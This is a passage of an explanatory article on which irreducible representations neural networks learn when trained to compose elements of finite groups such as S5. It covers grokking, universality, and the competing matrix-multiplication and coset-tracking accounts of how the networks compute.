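# Which irreducible representations neural networks learn when trained on finite group composition

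## The composition task and the irreducible representations of S5

In the group composition task, a neural network receives two elements a and b of a finite group and must output their product ab. A group is a set whose members combine in pairs according to a fixed rule. Most of the research uses S5, the group of all 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Mathematicians have a complete list of the group's irreducible representations, which are natural building blocks for a solution, so researchers can check which of them a trained network uses. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) reported that networks build their answers from irreducible representations, though not from the same ones in every run. Researchers have since disagreed about whether that description is right and what determines which representations a network learns.

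### Permutations, products and cosets

Five cards lie in a row in the order A B C D E. The rearrangement s swaps the cards in the first and second places, and t swaps the cards in the second and third. Doing s and then t turns the row into B A C D E and then into B C A D E. Doing t first gives A C B D E and then C A B D E. The two results differ, so order matters. Products here are read from right to left, as in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023), so ab means "do b, then a". The first result is therefore ts and the second is st.

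A group's rule for combining elements must meet three conditions. Brackets make no difference, so (ab)c = a(bc). There is an identity element e such that ea = ae = a for every element a. Every element a also has an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it. The rearrangements of five cards, which form S5, meet all three conditions. A group is abelian if ab = ba for every pair of elements, as when adding hours on a clock face. S5 is non-abelian. Chughtai and colleagues made it their main example partly because every finite group has the same structure as a subgroup of some permutation group.

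A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group under the same rule. The 24 permutations that leave the fifth card where it is form a subgroup H. Multiplying every element of H by a fixed element g gives the left coset gH or the right coset Hg, depending on the side g is on. The left cosets sort the 120 permutations by where the fifth card ends up, and the right cosets sort them by which card ends up in fifth place. There are five cosets of each kind, with 24 permutations in each coset.

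The subgroup A5 matters just as much. Any permutation can be written as a sequence of swaps, and the number of swaps for a given permutation is either always even or always odd. A5 consists of the 60 even permutations, and its only other coset consists of the 60 odd ones. Its left and right cosets coincide, so it is a "normal" subgroup. The only other normal subgroups of S5 are S5 itself and the subgroup containing only the identity.

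Composition in S5 can be written as a table with 120 rows and 120 columns, or 14,400 entries, in which row a and column b meet at the product ab. The usual experiment trains the network on a random 40% of the entries (5,760) and tests it on the remaining 8,640, where random guessing would be right about once in 120 tries. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained networks on S5 and many other operations, compared the task to a Sudoku puzzle. The network receives each element as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that the elements are permutations.

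### Turning permutations into matrices

A representation ρ assigns a square matrix ρ(a) to each group element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to composing elements, i.e. ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The matrices are d × d, where d is the representation's dimension. Representations express group composition in terms of linear algebra, which also makes up most of a neural network's computation.

The most obvious representation of S5 uses 5 by 5 permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Each matrix reorders a column of five numbers. This representation is reducible, meaning that it splits into smaller ones. If all five numbers are equal, reordering leaves the column unchanged. If they add up to zero, they still do after reordering. So the five-dimensional space splits into a line and a four-dimensional space, and every permutation maps each of these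 spaces to itself. With axes chosen to match this split, all 120 matrices consist of a 1 by 1 block and a 4 by 4 block, with zeros elsewhere.

An irreducible representation, or irrep, cannot be divided further in this way. A finite group has finitely many irreps, and every representation of the group is a combination of them. The squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the number of elements in the group. S5 has 120 elements and seven irreps, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120.

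The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation, so it carries no information and is left out of counts of learned irreps. The sign irrep assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. It obeys the product rule because composing two odd permutations gives an even one, just as adding two odd integers gives an even integer. The standard irrep is the 4 by 4 block left over from the permutation matrices. Its matrices are the symmetries of a four-dimensional tetrahedron with five corners, where each permutation becomes the rotation or reflection that permutes the corners in the same way. Multiplying each of these matrices by the permutation's sign gives a different four-dimensional irrep, standard-sign.

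The larger three come from letting the standard irrep act on 4 by 4 arrays, a construction set out in Durham University's *Character theory*. Antisymmetric arrays have six free entries and give the 6-dimensional irrep, 6d. Symmetric arrays have ten free entries, and the space they form splits into the trivial irrep, the standard irrep and a new 5-dimensional irrep. Multiplying the new one by the sign gives the second 5-dimensional irrep. Chughtai and colleagues call this pair 5d-a and 5d-b but do not give their construction, so a reader cannot tell from the names alone which is which.

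### Characters and faithfulness

Each irrep of S5 has 120 matrices, one for each permutation, and each matrix can be summarised by a single number called its character. The character χ(g) is the trace of the matrix for g, the sum of its diagonal entries. Permutations with the same cycle pattern have the same character, because they differ only by a relabelling of the objects, which does not change the trace. (A cycle moves some of the objects round in a ring, so a swap is a 2-cycle.) These permutations form a conjugacy class, and S5 has seven classes. The characters below come from Groupprops' *Linear representation theory of symmetric group:S5*, with the number of permutations in each class in brackets.

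| Irrep | Identity (1) | One swap (10) | Two swaps (15) | 3-cycle (20) | 3-cycle and swap (20) | 4-cycle (30) | 5-cycle (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Standard-sign | 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5-dimensional, first | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5-dimensional, second | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
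| 6d | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each entry in the standard row is the number of objects that the permutation leaves in place, minus one. A single swap leaves three in place, so its entry is 2, while a 5-cycle leaves none, so its entry is −1.

The largest value in every row is in the identity column, where it equals the representation's dimension. This holds for any finite group, and a permutation has the same value only if its matrix is the identity matrix. The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose for these networks depends on this maximum at the identity.

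The peak also shows whether a representation is faithful, meaning that it assigns different matrices to different elements. In the rows for the five larger irreps, the highest value occurs only at the identity, so all five are faithful. The other two irreps of S5 are unfaithful, since the sign row has the value 1 on all 60 even permutations and the trivial row has it on all 120 permutations. A network that relied on the sign alone could only rule out half of the possible answers, whereas any one of the five faithful irreps contains enough information to identify the product.

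Rows for different irreps are also uncorrelated across the group. For example, the products of the sign and standard rows, weighted by class size, sum to 4 − 20 + 0 + 20 + 20 + 0 − 24 = 0. A researcher can therefore measure how strongly a network uses one irrep without including contributions from another.

### Splitting a list of 120 numbers

The network represents each group element with an embedding, a vector of learned numbers. The values of one coordinate across all 120 elements define a function f on the group. Any such function is a sum of seven parts, one for each irrep.

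Lists like this also occur outside machine learning. Tufts University's *Representations and the symmetric group* (2024) analyzes a data set from the statistician Persi Diaconis, 5,738 ballots on which voters ranked five candidates. A ranking is a permutation, so counting the ballots for each possible ranking gives a list of 120 numbers. The trivial part of that list is the average count. The standard part shows how much more or less often than average each candidate came in each place. One of the 5-dimensional irreps captures effects of pairs, such as two candidates sharing the top two places more often than their separate popularity would explain.

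The split works because an irrep of dimension d has d² matrix entries, and each entry, read across the group, is itself a list of 120 numbers. All these lists are perpendicular to one another, and there are exactly 120 of them, so together they form a complete set of axes. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, write the component of f along an irrep ρ as a d by d matrix,

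f̂[ρ] = (1/120) Σ f(g) ρ(g⁻¹), summed over all g,

and recover the original list from these matrices by

f(g) = Σ d · tr( f̂[ρ] ρ(g) ), summed over all irreps ρ.

The part of f belonging to ρ can also be computed from the characters alone, without the matrices. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) uses a classical formula that gives its value at x as (d/120) Σ χ(g) f(g⁻¹x). For the sign irrep, this value is half the difference between the average of f over even permutations and its average over odd ones if x is even, and the negative of that if x is odd.

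The squared length of the list is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, so each irrep has a well-defined share of the total. Before training, the weights are random and have no preferred direction. An irrep of dimension d corresponds to d² of the 120 directions, so its average share is d²/120, as Chughtai and colleagues note for their embeddings. This is 0.8% for each of the trivial and sign irreps, 13.3% for each 4-dimensional irrep, 20.8% for each 5-dimensional one and 30% for the 6-dimensional one.

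So 6d starts with 36 times the share of the sign irrep, but only because it has 36 times as many directions. Each of the 120 directions holds the same amount on average. In a single random coordinate, the sign share typically differs from its 0.8% average by more than that average, while the 6d share differs from its 30% average by only about a fifth of that average.

For cyclic groups all of this is the ordinary Fourier transform. The cyclic group C_n consists of the numbers 0 to n − 1 under addition that wraps round at n. It is abelian, so over the complex numbers all its irreps are one-dimensional, and there are n of them: ρ_k(g) = e^(2πikg/n), for k from 0 to n − 1. Put this into the formula for f̂, with n in place of 120, and it becomes

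f̂(k) = (1/n) Σ f(g) e^(−2πikg/n),

the discrete Fourier transform that engineers use to split a signal into frequencies. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, accordingly describe the irreps of a general group as matrix-valued harmonics. Network weights are real numbers, so the frequencies k and n − k always come together, as a cosine and a sine. In real terms the pair is a 2 by 2 rotation matrix through the angle 2πkg/n, with character 2cos(2πkg/n). When Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on C113, which is addition modulo 113, the choice of irreps was a choice among 56 such frequencies. All of them have the same dimension, which is one reason why S5 is the more revealing test of whether size matters.

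### The standard network

Chughtai and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of 119 zeros and a single 1, whose position identifies the group element. The left input a and the right input b have separate embeddings of 256 numbers each. With a shared embedding and no record of position, the network would give the same output for ab and ba. The two embeddings together feed 128 hidden neurons with no bias term. These are ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A last layer, the unembedding, converts the 128 outputs into 120 logits, one score per possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's prediction.

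Nothing non-linear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so the two steps collapse into one. Neuron i computes

n_i(a, b) = ReLU( u_i(a) + v_i(b) ),

and contributes w_i(c) · n_i(a, b) to the logit of answer c. Each neuron thus amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, u_i, v_i and w_i, and each list splits by irreps in the way described above. The only step at which information about a can interact with information about b is the ReLU.

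Chughtai and colleagues trained the network with AdamW, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.001. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each update, was set to 1. Each update used the whole training set, so the 250,000 training steps were also 250,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The network has roughly 142,000 weights, far more than it needs to fit the 5,760 training examples. They chose this size because smaller networks often failed to generalize.

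Stander and colleagues repeated this setup on S5 with 128 runs that differed in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random choices. Jeong and colleagues follow the same setup closely. In the theoretical work of He and colleagues, the networks square the input to each neuron instead of applying a ReLU as the others do, and they train on the entire table, which leaves no test set. Their results are therefore not interchangeable with those of the other two groups.

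### Grokking

Networks trained on this task show a delay that Power and colleagues discovered and named grokking. A network gets every training example right early on, but its accuracy on unseen products stays near chance. Much later, with no change in the data or settings, test accuracy climbs quickly to 100%. Chughtai and colleagues saw this consistently across 50 seeds on S5. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, all 20 networks had memorized the training set by step 390, but the median network needed 64,050 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. The fastest took 27,600 steps and the slowest 160,500.

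The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. Power and colleagues, using a small transformer (the architecture behind language models), found that when the network trained on about 25–30% of the S5 table, removing one percentage point of training data lengthened the median delay by 40 to 50%. They also found that with weight decay, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training.

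The general solution forms gradually, well before test accuracy jumps. Chughtai and colleagues tracked this in one S5 network by computing two modified versions of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The first kept only the parts of the hidden layer that belonged to the irreps the network eventually used, which tracks the general solution. The second removed those parts and used only the training data, which tracks memorization. The network memorized the training data in roughly the first 2,000 epochs. From then until about epoch 87,000, the general solution formed while test accuracy barely moved. Between epochs 87,000 and 120,000, the memorized solution faded and test accuracy rose. On their account, weight decay drives this change because the general solution achieves the same result with smaller weights. Jeong and colleagues instead attribute the delay to the time a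 network takes to find suitable directions among the 120. On either explanation, an irrep can be well established in the weights long before test accuracy rises, so the order in which irreps appear has to be measured from the weights or logits, not the accuracy curve.

### Strong and weak universality

The task is of wider interest because it bears on the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and a circuit is the set of weights that computes with it. Earlier research on image models found curve detectors in the early layers of many different networks, which gave the hypothesis some support. Universality matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, because if it holds, researchers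 can learn something about other models by carefully studying one small model. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if it fails, effort should shift towards automated tools that work directly on the models people care about.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of universality. Strong universality is the hypothesis that the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, networks draw on a common family of features and circuits, but which ones they learn varies somewhat arbitrarily. In group composition the features are irreps and the circuits are the weights that manipulate them, which makes both versions unusually easy to test. S5 has six non-trivial irreps, and any of the 62 combinations that include at least one of the five faithful ones could in principle solve the task. If strong universality holds, the same combination should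 recur from seed to seed, and Chughtai and colleagues would also expect its members to appear in a consistent order. Weak universality requires only that whatever a network learns comes from the list of irreps. They concluded in favour of the weak version and against the strong one.

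## The case that networks multiply representation matrices

In February 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compose group elements by multiplying representation matrices, a method they called group composition via representations. They knew of no earlier description of it. Later researchers confirmed that individual neurons specialise in single irreps but revised the account of what those neurons compute.

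### Look up, multiply, score

For an irrep ρ, the method has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. Give each possible answer c the score tr( ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) ), which equals the character χ(abc⁻¹).

On this account the embeddings store the look-up table, the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication and the unembedding does the scoring. Written out, the score is

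tr( ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) ) = Σ ρ(ab)_ij ρ(c⁻¹)_ji, summed over all i and j.

For a given c, the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) are fixed numbers, so the score is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(ab), which one layer of weights can compute. The look-up is equally easy, because the single 1 in each input list selects one column of stored numbers. Multiplying the two matrices is the hard part, because both change with the input and a ReLU network cannot directly multiply two changing quantities.

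In the card example, s swapped the first two cards and t swapped the second and third. Suppose the network receives a = t and b = s, so the right answer is ts, a 3-cycle. With the standard irrep, ts scores χ(e) = 4. The answers t and s each score 2, because ts · t⁻¹ and ts · s⁻¹ are both single swaps. The identity scores 1, as does st, the product in the wrong order.

### Why the right answer scores highest

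The method depends on each character being largest at the identity. To prove this, take any element g of a group with n elements. Since gⁿ is the identity element, ρ(g)ⁿ = I. Every eigenvalue λ of ρ(g) therefore satisfies λⁿ = 1, so it has absolute value 1 and its real part is at most 1. The character at g is the trace of ρ(g), which is the sum of the eigenvalues, so for a real d × d matrix ρ(g) it is at most d. It equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1. In that case ρ(g) is the identity matrix, because any matrix with a power equal to the identity is diagonalizable.

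With g = abc⁻¹, the correct answer c = ab gives g = e and scores d. If ρ is faithful, every other answer gives a matrix different from the identity and scores less than d. An unfaithful irrep, such as sign, gives some wrong answers the same score as the correct one.

A network can run the method for several irreps at once and add the scores. Every irrep's score reaches its maximum at c = ab, while wrong answers that score high under one irrep often score low under another. Under the standard irrep, the right answer scores 4, and the best wrong answers are the ten that differ from ab by a single swap, which score 2. The sign irrep gives the right answer +1 and all ten of those −1. With equal weights on the two irreps, the right answer scores 5 and those ten score 1. The best wrong answers are now the ones that differ from ab by a 3-cycle, which score 1 + 1 = 2, so the margin grows from 2 to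 3.

If a network used all seven irreps in the right proportions, the wrong answers would cancel completely. Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025), in *Learning words in groups*, prove a formula for the multiplication table of any finite group, which for S5 becomes

Σ (d/120) χ_ρ(abc⁻¹) = 1 if c = ab, and 0 otherwise, summed over all irreps ρ.

For an answer one swap away from ab, the terms d · χ are 1, −1, 8, −8, 5, −5 and 0, which add up to 0. For the right answer, ab, the terms are the squares of the dimensions, which add up to 120. A network that uses only two or three irreps computes only part of this sum, but its answer is still correct as long as ab has the largest logit.

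### Modular addition as a special case

The method generalizes one that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had found in small transformers trained on modular addition. Those networks turned addition into rotation about a circle. For addition modulo 113 and a frequency k, let ω = 2πk/113. The embeddings contained cos(ωa), sin(ωa), cos(ωb) and sin(ωb), which are the entries of the 2 by 2 rotation matrices ρ_k(a) and ρ_k(b). Multiplying the matrices gives the usual angle-addition formulas, since the top-left entry of the product is

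cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb) = cos(ω(a + b)).

The score for answer c is the trace of a rotation through the angle ω(a + b − c), which equals 2cos(ω(a + b − c)). Nanda and colleagues had found logits of this form, so Chughtai and colleagues could treat an apparent trick with trigonometric identities as multiplication of the cyclic group's representation matrices.

Each of the 56 frequencies is faithful, because 113 is prime, but a network that used only one would have a tiny margin. The right answer would score 2, and the nearest wrong answers would score 2cos(2π/113), or about 1.997. The nearest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding frequencies widens the gap. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports in its survey of earlier work that the original transformers used between three and eight frequencies. It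 also reports that other training settings produced networks with qualitatively different mechanisms, so rotation is not the only solution that networks find, even for addition.

### The sign circuit

The sign irrep is the one case in which researchers can follow the multiplication neuron by neuron. Its matrices are single numbers, so the network only has to compute sign(a) · sign(b). Write s for sign(a) and t for sign(b), each of which is +1 or −1. (These are numbers here, not the swaps of the card example.) Four ReLU neurons are enough:

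| s | t | ReLU(s + t) | ReLU(−s − t) | ReLU(s − t) | ReLU(−s + t) | First two minus last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is always 2st. The unembedding supplies the plus and minus signs and multiplies by sign(c), so the circuit raises the logit of every answer with the same parity as ab and lowers the others. The formula in the appendix by Chughtai and colleagues adds all four outputs, which would give 2 for every input. But their description of the unembedding includes the minus signs, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) derives the circuit with them.

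None of the four neurons computes the product alone. For inputs of ±1,

ReLU(s + t) = (1 + s + t + st) / 2,

so the neuron's output contains s and t in the same amounts as the wanted term st. The other three neurons have the same four terms with different signs, and in the combination above everything except st cancels. This matters for the larger irreps, where most of what the neurons produce is likewise unwanted.

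Wu and colleagues also give a two-neuron version. It uses the identity |s − t| = 1 − st and leaves a surplus term that depends only on c. A network with an adjustable constant for each logit can remove that term. Chughtai and colleagues' networks had no such constants and often had exactly four sign neurons.

### Inside the main S5 network

The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely learned the sign and standard irreps and none of the other four. They first compared its outputs with the pattern the method predicts for each irrep, χ(abc⁻¹). The 14,400 input pairs and 120 possible answers give 1,728,000 logits, and each pattern has the same number of values. After subtracting the average logit for each input, they measured the cosine of the angle between the logits and each pattern. This logit similarity was 0.509 for sign, 0.767 for standard and zero for the rest. The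 patterns of different irreps are perpendicular, so the squared similarities add up, and together the two patterns explained 84.8% of the variance of the logits.

The embeddings were even cleaner. In both the left and right embeddings, the standard irrep accounted for 93.0% of the variance and the sign irrep for 6.95%, leaving almost nothing. In the unembedding, the shares were 84.5% and 9.58%, with 5.96% left over. The two irreps span 4² + 1 = 17 directions, so the embeddings had rank 17 out of a possible 120. At the start of training, those 17 directions would have held about 14% of the variance.

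The 128 hidden neurons fell into separate groups. Seven handled the sign irrep, 119 handled the standard irrep, and two never switched on. Of the seven sign neurons, two responded when both permutations were even, two when both were odd and two when a was even and b odd. A single neuron covered the remaining case and seems to have served two copies of the circuit. For each group of neurons, Chughtai and colleagues measured how much of the output variance came from the entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab):

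| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The formula for ReLU(s + t) predicts the equal shares for the sign neurons. A change of axes also recovered the standard matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. This did not work for any irrep that the network had not learned. In the same axes, the weights from the standard neurons to the logits formed the sparse pattern that computes the trace of a product of two 4 by 4 matrices.

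They then removed parts of the network and measured the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 120 answers gives a loss of ln 120, or about 4.79.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hidden layer: remove ρ(ab) for standard | 7.55 |
| Hidden layer: remove ρ(ab) for sign | 0.0009 |
| Hidden layer: substitute the exact entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
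| Unembedding: keep only the 17 directions | 12% lower |
| Unembedding: keep only what lies outside them | 4.80 |
| Logits: remove the standard pattern | 7.23 |
| Logits: remove the sign pattern | 0.0006 |
| Logits: remove both patterns | 7.60 |

Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms from the hidden layer left the loss unchanged, even though they make up most of the neurons' output. Keeping only the two character patterns in the logits reduced the loss by 70%. (The same passage also states that removing the remaining 15% of the logits makes no difference. That appears to be the same operation with a different result, but on neither figure does the network need the rest.)

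In this network, the standard irrep identifies the product and the sign irrep increases the network's confidence in it. Without the standard pattern, the loss is 7.23, which is worse than guessing. Parity alone would narrow the choice to 60 answers and give a loss of ln 60, or 4.09, so the other logits must favour wrong answers. Removing the sign pattern multiplies the loss by about 250, but the typical probability of the right answer stays above 99.9%.

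### Seven groups and two architectures

To test whether the account held more widely, Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: the cyclic groups C113 and C118; the dihedral groups D59 and D61 (the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides); and S5, A5 and S6 (the 720 permutations of six objects). They used two architectures, the plain network with a single hidden layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), and a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons, which reads a, b and an equals sign as a sequence. They trained each combination of group and architecture with four seeds, for a total of 56 networks.

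The look-up tables appeared in every group and in both architectures. In the MLPs, the irreps that a network had learned explained, on average, at least 99% of the variance of its embeddings and between 93% and 99% of the variance of its unembedding. In the transformers, they explained an average of 94% to 99.9% of the variance of the embeddings. The ρ(ab) terms were also present in every group, though they made up only 9% to 13% of the hidden-layer variance in the MLPs and 8% to 17% in the transformers. Removing them raised the average loss to between 6 and 12 in the MLPs and to 9 or more in the transformers. In a separate check on S5 with hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, all the networks that generalized were consistent with this account.

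Two other measures gave less clear-cut results. The first is the share of logit variance that the characters explain, given below as the range over four seeds. The second compares an MLP's ordinary test loss with its loss when the hidden layer keeps only the ρ(ab) terms of the learned irreps, with both losses averaged over the seeds.

| Group | Logit variance explained, MLPs | Logit variance explained, transformers | Test loss, MLPs | Loss with ρ(ab) terms only, MLPs |
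|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 93–98% | 95–98% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.9 × 10⁻³ |
| C118 | 97–98% | 97–99% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.6 × 10⁻³ |
| D59 | 49–57% | 46–68% | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D61 | 50–55% | 41–59% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| S5 | 39–85% | 59–73% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| S6 | 35–64% | 45–66% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A5 | 44–51% | 25–63% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

In all 20 MLPs trained on non-abelian groups, keeping only the ρ(ab) terms in the hidden layer lowered the loss, which is good evidence that these networks had no other useful way of computing the answer. But the loss rose in 14 of the 16 cyclic networks, typically by a factor of hundreds or more, and in one C118 transformer it rose from 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ to about 1. Chughtai and colleagues summarise the table as showing that this restriction does not affect performance, which is wrong for the cyclic groups. Something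 outside the retained terms was helping those networks, even though the characters explained almost all the variance of their logits.

### How strong is the evidence for multiplication?

For the non-abelian groups, the difficulty is in the logits. If the logits were purely sums of characters, characters would account for 100% of them in every network. In the four S5 MLPs, the figures were 39%, 59%, 60% and 85%. The closely studied network had the highest, at 84.8%. Two of the four learned the same pair of irreps, sign and standard, but still differed by 26 percentage points.

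Chughtai and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the architecture. ReLU neurons can only approximate the product of two matrices, and they also produce large amounts of ρ(a) and ρ(b). The hidden layer holds these by-products in directions that are not perpendicular to those holding ρ(ab), so the unembedding cannot fully separate them from ρ(ab), and some reach the logits. They suspect that cyclic groups do better because the ordinary Fourier transform has special orthogonality properties. Their view that the shortfall is noise from imperfect multiplication is supported by the improvement in loss when they remove it.

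The 11.3% share of ρ(ab) in the standard neurons is a less serious problem than it looks. The sign neurons multiply perfectly with a share of only 33.3%, because the unwanted terms cancel later. A ReLU also passes on much of its input whatever the task. If a neuron's two inputs were independent and normally distributed, linear terms would make up about 73% of its output variance, close to the 77% that ρ(a) and ρ(b) account for here. The case still lacks a worked-out scheme, like the one for sign, that shows how the 119 standard neurons combine so that the unwanted terms cancel and ρ(ab) remains.

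Chughtai and colleagues offer a sketch. In suitable axes most entries of the matrices are −1, 0 or 1, and for such numbers

xy = R(x + y) + R(−x − y) − R(x − y) − R(y − x), where R(z) = ReLU(z − 1).

This formula needs bias terms, which their network lacks. It also needs too many neurons. Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 products of entries, and at four neurons each that makes 256 neurons, twice as many as the network has. They expected networks to find a method that needs fewer products, such as Volker Strassen's, which multiplies 2 by 2 matrices with seven products instead of eight. Applied twice, Strassen's method needs 49 products for 4 by 4 matrices, or 196 neurons, which is still too many. The network must therefore be approximating the product or doing something else.

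Nor does the recovery of ρ(ab) from the hidden layer settle the matter. The logits are a linear function of the hidden layer, and for any irrep

ρ(ab) = (d/120) Σ χ(abc⁻¹) ρ(c), summed over all c in S5.

If the logits contain the character pattern, then fixed weights can recover ρ(ab) from them, and therefore from the hidden layer. Any mechanism that produced such logits would pass this test, whether or not it multiplied matrices. The ablations are similarly limited, because they show which directions the answer depends on but not how the neurons compute the values along them.

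Modular addition has an example of such a mechanism. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research in which many ReLU neurons together approximate an integral whose value is the correct score, cos(ω(a + b − c)), multiplied by |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|. A true matrix product would not have this extra factor. The factor shrinks the signal for some input pairs, which is one reason such a network needs several frequencies even though the representation at each frequency is faithful.

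Some later results favour multiplication, but they come from networks for which it is easier. Shutman and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a layer that multiplies pairs of neurons directly. They restricted the weights to one irrep at a time and varied the number of neurons. In the cases they could check, the error became very small once the network had as many neurons as an efficient Strassen-type scheme requires. This shows that gradient descent can find efficient schemes for matrix products when multiplication is built in, but leaves open whether ReLU networks find them. A theorem by He and colleagues shows that each neuron ends up with a single irrep in networks that square their inputs. That agrees with the clean separation into sign and standard neurons, although the theorem does not cover ReLU networks.

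The strongest challenge comes from closer study of the ReLU networks. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and confirmed that each neuron belongs to one irrep, but they object that the 2023 account treats the ReLU step as a black box. In the 55 networks that fitted their own explanation, all the neurons for a given irrep depended on its matrices only through their product with the same fixed vector. For the standard irrep, the hidden layer therefore receives only four numbers about each input, while a full matrix has 16 entries. Stander and colleagues, using the original architecture, found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep, and concluded that the other neurons track coset membership.

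## The case that networks track cosets

In December 2023 Stander and colleagues reported that the same networks solve the task in a different way. They studied 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 larger ones trained on S6, and found that almost every neuron's response depends only on which coset of some subgroup each input belongs to. On their account, a network determines which cosets contain the product, and this identifies the product because only one permutation lies in all of them. In October 2024 Wu and colleagues argued that the irrep and coset descriptions are both correct for single neurons, and that combining them shows how the neurons work together.

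### Neurons that are constant on cosets

When Stander and colleagues plotted u(a) and v(b), the two numbers that a neuron adds before the ReLU, they found that one neuron had a handful of distinct values instead of 120. The permutations that shared a value formed a coset of F20, a subgroup of S5 with 20 elements. (If the five objects carry the labels 0 to 4, F20 consists of the maps x → mx + k modulo 5, where m is not zero.)

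To check every neuron in the same way, they defined a score for a list of numbers f and a subgroup H:

C_H(f) = Σ Var(f on gH) / Var(f), summed over the cosets gH.

If f is constant on each coset, every variance in the sum is zero, so the score is zero. If f is unrelated to H, each coset has about as much variance as the whole list, and the score is close to the number of cosets. One F20 neuron scored 2.96 after 100,000 training steps. F20 has six cosets, so the average variance within a coset had already fallen to about half the overall variance. By step 130,000 the score was below 10⁻⁵.

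S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough to test every subgroup on every neuron. The subgroup containing only the identity has to be left out because its cosets hold one permutation each and so always score zero. More than 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1 for at least one subgroup, and the vast majority of those scored below 10⁻⁶.

These neurons also perform the group multiplication. Stander and colleagues deleted all neurons with a score of 1 or more, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still got every product right, but accuracy fell sharply in many others.

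### One card, one place

H₁ is the subgroup of permutations that leave the first card where it is, and H₅ is the subgroup of those that leave the fifth card where it is. Each is a copy of S4, the group of permutations of four objects. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron whose left values u(a) are constant on the right cosets of H₁ and whose right values v(b) are constant on the left cosets of H₅. This means that u(a) depends only on the original place of the card that a moves to first place, and v(b) depends only on where b puts the fifth card.

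| Place | u(a), if a moves the card in this place to first place | v(b), if b moves the fifth card to this place |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | −4 |
| Second | 2 | −2 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | −2 | 2 |
| Fifth | −4 | 4 |

In the product ab, b acts first. Suppose b moves the fifth card to second place, so v(b) = −2. The card then reaches first place only if a moves the second card to first place, in which case u(a) = 2 and the sum is zero. The same holds in every row, so u(a) + v(b) is zero exactly when ab moves the fifth card to first place. The 24 permutations that do this form a right coset of H₁ that is also a left coset of H₅.

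Of the 25 combinations of left and right values, five sum to zero, ten to a positive number and ten to a negative one. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so a positive output means that the product is outside the shared coset, but a zero output can occur whether the product is inside or outside it. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active for the ten negative combinations. The two outputs add up to |u(a) + v(b)|, which is zero only when the product is in the coset.

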